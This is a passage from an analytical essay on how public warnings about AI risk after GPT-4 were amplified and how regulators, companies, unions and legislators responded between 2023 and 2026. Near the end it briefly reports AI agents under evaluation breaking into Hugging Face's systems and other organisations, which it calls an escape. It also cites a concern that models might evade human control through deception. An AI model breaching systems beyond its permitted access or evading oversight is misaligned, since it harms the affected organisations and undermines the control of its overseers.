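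A warning can raise concern even when someone reads it alone, without seeing that others are worried. This is only mild evidence that the message itself has an effect, because Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warning or how many people agreed with it. They also adapted their headlines from real ones, which often report that experts are alarmed about extinction. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, so they may have produced general unease more than any particular inference.

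The results also do not show how much the first warnings mattered. Most participants in 2024 had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing such a warning again. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up after days or weeks. The effect of five headlines could easily fade, as perceived risk did in the British study of genetically modified food.

Smaller studies with weaker designs report larger effects. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* summarises ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Depending on the article or video, between 26 and 64 percent of participants gave a higher estimate of the risk of extinction afterwards. The study counted any increase as a success and any fall as no effect. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so some participants would have counted as successes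 even if the article or video had not influenced them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 people at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 rose from 50 to 70 percent. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their initial median was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. They also listened among others who had made the same choice, so the result mixes the effect of the argument with the effect of the crowd, which an experiment should keep separate.

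*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to varying the source of a warning. It randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four texts: a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a vivid scenario of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older essay by Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies; or an ordinary magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Because each author makes a different argument, the design cannot separate the effect of the author's standing from that of the argument's strength. Separating them would require giving everyone the same text, attributed to different authors.

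The most useful evidence on how groups differ comes from campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, did more to raise concern. The researchers wanted to know what would mobilise the public, so a message could do badly in their test and still frighten people. But if extinction was a poor theme for everyone, differences between groups' reactions to the extinction statement may explain little about who became worried in 2023.

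Warnings about ordinary mistakes can also lower people's trust in a chatbot. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people saw notices about the risks of relying on AI for health information and 116 did not. On a five-point scale, those who saw a notice trusted the models less (2.73, compared with 3.13), a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They were no more confident about when to rely on the models. OpenAI published the risks of its own product, and readers of such a warning may likewise trust the product less without knowing any better what to do about it.

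### Nobody in charge

The people in the chains were mostly strangers who met or wrote to each other once. In ordinary life, a worried friend can bring the subject up every week, but people eventually stop listening to a friend who is always worried about something. So it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate how easily people are alarmed.

The experiments also stop before anyone in authority reacts. No company withdrew triclosan and no minister called a summit while the volunteers were discussing it, whereas at Love Canal much of the fear followed what officials did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which suggests that individual readers may be able to worry about two kinds of harm at once but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

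## Institutional responses and ripple effects

On 30 March 2023 alone, a regulator ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data, and a campaign group asked the US government to block further releases of GPT-4. Kasperson and colleagues compared such consequences to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, but in 2023 several possible causes occurred at about the same time. Officials and executives may have been reacting to GPT-4, ChatGPT or the public warnings, or carrying out plans they had made years before.

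Their documents usually name one of these. The documents are imperfect evidence of motive, because officials have to give reasons that the law recognises. A data protection official who was worried about human extinction would still have had to justify her order on data protection grounds.

### The first regulators to act

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order 16 days after GPT-4's release and one day after the press reported the pause letter. The timing makes it tempting to read the order as a response to one or the other. The grounds do not support that reading. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four:

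- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

All four concern ChatGPT as it was at the time. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, states that the authority's inquiry began with press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March. The fault exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. So there was an accident after all, though a small one, and it showed that the managers had lost control of something. Liguori and Foco also mention months of heavy media coverage, which may be why a modest data breach got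 such a fast response.

The authority's conditions for lifting the order also suggest that it was more concerned with privacy and users' ages than with the model itself. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to publish a clear privacy notice, choose a different legal basis for using people's data, let them correct or delete false statements, and ask users their age. OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. It did enough for Italians to regain access to ChatGPT in late April.

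Any cascade among regulators was weak. No other EU country copied the ban, although the order was public and every national authority was applying the same law. Europe's data authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT instead.

The case went on for three years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to notify it of the data breach and for not running a public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds. Under EU law, a company with a single European base answers mainly to the authority in that base's country. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the Garante should have passed the whole case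 to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The fine's annulment does not show whether the original concern was justified. At the start of 2025, the Garante had also restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The regulator seems to act when a chatbot becomes popular very quickly and its makers appear to handle data poorly, regardless of the underlying model.

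### A complaint that names GPT-4

On the same day as the Italian order, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group in Washington, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), is the clearest case of an institution responding to GPT-4 by name. CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4.

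Much of CAIDP's evidence came from OpenAI. CAIDP quoted the system card on bias, weapons and "emergent risky behavior", and argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 fully aware of these risks. It also used the acceleration forecasts, pointing out that OpenAI had not waited even though its own forecasters had predicted that a six-month delay would help. The 1988 table covers managers who hide a risk or play it down, but CAIDP blamed managers for selling a product after publishing its risks.

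Under US law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The group therefore had to base its case on harm to present consumers, and it concentrated on bias, children's safety, privacy and secrecy about training data. It also discussed existential risk, though it conceded that this lay outside the FTC's authority.

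CAIDP also altered the pause letter's request when relaying it. It said the signatories had called for a halt to "the further deployment of LLMs, such as GPT-4" and described this as "precisely the focus" of its complaint. The letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and sought no limits on GPT-4 itself. CAIDP quoted the letter correctly a few lines later. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint was more a further action by one of the signatories than an independent ripple effect.

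The complaint also includes a prediction from Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors. Clark had compared GPT-4 to an early oil refinery and expected "political snapbacks" once the world understood GPT-4 "and what it represents". He was predicting a reaction to GPT-4's signal value, though he did not use that term.

The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in July and sent the company a 20-page demand for records, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), says the demand concerned OpenAI's products based on large language models, such as ChatGPT, and covered privacy, data security and harm to people's reputations. The FTC rarely brings cases about reputational harm, according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation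 Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023), which connects the agency's interest in the issue to ChatGPT's fabrications, including made-up news articles and court decisions.

CAIDP may have prompted the investigation, since both raised privacy and safety concerns, but by then the press was full of reports of invented facts and the FTC had reasons of its own. Others thought the FTC had gone too far. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz questioned its authority over AI, citing the demand and the GPT-4 system card. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* points out that many such inquiries end without enforcement. This one does not seem to have produced any public action against OpenAI. In a later inquiry into companion chatbots, the FTC again asked about products in use, specifically how companies monitor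 for negative effects before and after release.

### Companies and workers

On 2 May 2023, shares in Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, lost almost half their value. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, had told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was hurting growth in new customers. GPT-4 came out in March, but Rosensweig named ChatGPT, and most students were using the free version, which did not run on GPT-4.

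The damage spread from Chegg to other companies, much as it had spread after the Tylenol poisonings. Shares in Pearson, a textbook publisher, fell by about 15 percent the same day as Chegg's, and those in the language-learning company Duolingo fell by about 10 percent. Investors were reacting to the threat of competition rather than a fear of being hurt. They thought that a free chatbot would take Chegg's customers, and wondered which company might be next. Chegg and Duolingo were themselves adopting the technology rather than shunning it. Chegg had announced only weeks earlier that it was building a tutor on GPT-4, and Duolingo had been one of OpenAI's launch partners.

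Kasperson and colleagues include lost sales among the secondary effects of a risk event, along with protest, higher insurance costs and tighter regulation. They attribute the lost sales to fear of the product or its maker, and do not discuss sales lost because a rival's product is attractive. An analyst who counted every fall in share prices as social amplification of risk would therefore include ordinary economic effects that the framework does not explain. Cascade models could explain part of the fall in Pearson's share price, since investors watch one another, but Pearson's shareholders had also just learned something relevant from a company in a similar business.

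Bans on chatbots at work are closer to what the framework describes, because the employers did fear harm. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and within days reporters found similar limits at several other large banks. Samsung banned such tools for some staff in May, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Neither the banks nor Samsung acted out of worry about what a later model might do. The banks acted before GPT-4's public release, and Samsung was responding to its own leak.

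The banks imposed their restrictions close together and watch each other closely, so some may have copied others. But they also had the same rules on keeping records and protecting clients' information, and lawyers reading the same rules tend to give the same advice. Distinguishing copying from independent decisions would require knowing which banks had decided before they heard about JPMorgan's restrictions.

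Screenwriters won more durable protection. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023 and settled in September after 148 days. Under the new contract, studios could not credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and had to tell writers if material they were given was AI-generated. On 7 March, a week before GPT-4's release, members had already approved a list of demands that included limits on AI. The release may have helped keep AI near the top of that list. Months of public argument about machines that could write probably helped too, as did the studios' early reluctance to negotiate limits on AI. Both sides assumed the technology worked, and they disputed who would control it and who would be paid.

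### Rules for models that did not yet exist

Legislators were less directly connected to OpenAI than its regulators or customers were, and they mentioned the warnings more often in their documents. But nearly all the laws and bodies of 2023 had earlier origins.

The EU is the clearest example. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, so the law was a poor fit for a model that could be put to almost any use. National governments were working on this problem before ChatGPT's release, and on 6 December 2022, six days after it, they agreed a position that included rules for general-purpose AI. That was too early for GPT-4 to have caused the position or for ChatGPT to have had much influence on it.

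In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add more to the AI Act than it had before. In April, a dozen members working on the Act wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter, though they found parts of it alarmist, and called for an international summit. In June the Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many purposes, and its press release gave ChatGPT as the example. In these responses, officials mainly cited the warnings and the free chatbot rather than GPT-4.

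In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, partly because they wanted European companies to be able to catch up with competitors. Seven months earlier, an Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT in the country. Treating Italy as a single amplification station would miss the difference between the authority's response and the government's.

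In the United States, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the document listed GPT-4 first among its examples of released models. The pause letter had also used existing models as its threshold.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests for certain very large models, though it did not name GPT-4 or ChatGPT. The order defined these models partly by the danger that they might evade human control through deception. That concern is close to what the pause letter's signatories feared and very different from Italy's concern with privacy notices. Much of the rest of the order dealt with older issues, such as discrimination and the federal government's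 own use of AI.

On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, mainly to build national capability. Its purpose shifted towards safety over the next few months. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later, after the extinction statement had appeared, he announced the summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models.

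The British government's response is probably the best example of the warnings changing an institution, and it fits either account. Sunak had heard the warnings from people who had a great deal of private information and also an interest in how he responded. In the Bletchley declaration, governments defined "frontier" AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The declaration did not name GPT-4, but everyone present would have thought of it.

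### The two computing thresholds

Both the EU and the White House needed a way to say which models were powerful enough for special rules, and both chose the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. Training consists of a vast number of additions and multiplications. A company can estimate the total before it starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion, and the executive order set its main one at 10²⁶. (The order had a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.)

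OpenAI never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the training time. Leaked details suggest about 25,000 chips, each with a top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running at about 34 percent of it for roughly 95 days:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

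Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about twice the EU's threshold and about a fifth of the American one. The details are unconfirmed, but the true figure would have to be less than half the estimate to fall below the EU threshold, or nearly five times the estimate to cross the American one.

GPT-4 was probably below the American threshold but above the EU's. The American threshold was higher than every model then known, so the order's reporting duties for large models applied only to successors. That is consistent with treating GPT-4 mainly as a sign of what would come next. The EU's threshold also covered the existing generation.

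It is harder to show that anyone chose the numbers with GPT-4 in mind. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission said the figure was meant to capture the leading models of the time, but claimed that negotiators had not discussed whether it would apply to GPT-4. Both thresholds are also powers of ten, which people choose when they want a rough cut-off. European law therefore used GPT-4's generation of models as a yardstick, but only the voluntary commitments used GPT-4 by name.

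The EU also designed its threshold to be adjustable. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing and reporting serious incidents. But the European Commission explains that the underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that it can change the threshold, and can designate a smaller model because of its number of users or its access to tools.

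Lawyers at Pinsent Masons later saw arguments for moving the compute threshold in either direction. Regulators could raise it to exempt some of the many models that had come to exceed it, or lower it because DeepSeek had built a capable model with less computing power. They would have no reason to do either if they had wanted to keep the threshold permanently at the level of GPT-4.

### From pause requests to pauses

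Kasperson and colleagues thought that the indirect effects of a risk event depend less on deaths and injuries than on judgements about whether institutions can control the risk, whether someone is to blame, and whether the process of managing it is fair. This is hard to test with GPT-4 because there were few injuries to compare. A comparison is possible in the summer of 2026 because by then the same companies had caused publicly visible incidents.

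In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading laboratory agreed. Each would have fallen behind its rivals, and GPT-4's own tests had not shown a danger that required a pause.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had taken part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic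 (2026) described pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI paused training of its latest models after a further incident in September.

When the pause letter appeared in 2023, its organisers could not point to an AI system that had escaped. In 2026 one did escape, and the companies that had ignored the letter, despite its thousands of signatories, stopped some of their work because of evidence from their own systems. We would expect this from well-informed people responding to signal value, whereas a pure cascade should have moved the companies more in 2023.

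The comparison is imperfect. The companies were richer, their models were far more capable, and they faced much greater legal risks if they carried on. The first pauses were also short and partial, and OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model in early September. There was also some imitation. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that month for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. A company may match such a promise because it is alarmed, or because restraint puts it at less of a disadvantage when a rival shares it.

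The available surveys cannot show whether people worried less once they saw managers take charge. Pew's latest reading, in June 2026, came just before the incidents, so it is a good baseline for a later survey, but nobody seems to have published one yet. Even a later survey would have trouble separating the effect of the pauses from that of the break-ins, because most people heard about both in the same news stories. A pause can also suggest either that the managers are in control or that they are frightened themselves.

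The government's response is easier to compare, and it was no stronger in 2026, even though real incidents had occurred. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which could not be enforced in court. Biden's 2023 order had compelled companies to report, though it followed no accident. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026), an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September, but the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Perceived danger alone would predict a tougher response in 2026 than in 2023, so the difference between the two presidents' politics seems to explain more.

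### What lasted

The table gives the state of the main responses of 2023 in early October 2026.

| Response | What the record names | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | ChatGPT and a data breach | OpenAI complied within a month; a court annulled the later fine |
| CAIDP's complaint | GPT-4 and the pause letter | No public order against GPT-4 |
| FTC investigation | OpenAI's large language models | No public enforcement action; a wider inquiry in 2026 |
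| Writers' contract | Generative AI in general | Ran for its full term, to May 2026 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | ChatGPT and the warnings, added to earlier work | In force since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Neither model | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | The warnings, added to earlier work | Still testing models, as the AI Security Institute |

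The two responses most closely tied to GPT-4, the complaint and the executive order's reporting rule, have had the least lasting effect. Responses that officials added to work already under way have lasted better. This difference may have little to do with how people became alarmed. A president can quickly cancel a predecessor's order, whereas repealing the AI Act would take years of negotiation, and a public body with staff and a budget tends to survive.

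Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, and his next order on AI was about removing barriers to American leadership in the field. The revocation is hard to explain as the collapse of an informational cascade, because nothing published around January 2025 suggested that large models were safer than Biden's officials had thought. Public concern did not fall when the order was revoked, either. The social amplification framework does not explain the revocation any better, because the new administration's stated reason was competition between countries, which the framework treats as neither amplification nor attenuation.

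California adopted the order's threshold after the order had been revoked. Its September 2025 law on advanced AI models defined them as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By then, several models had probably exceeded that threshold, which was out of reach when GPT-4 came out.
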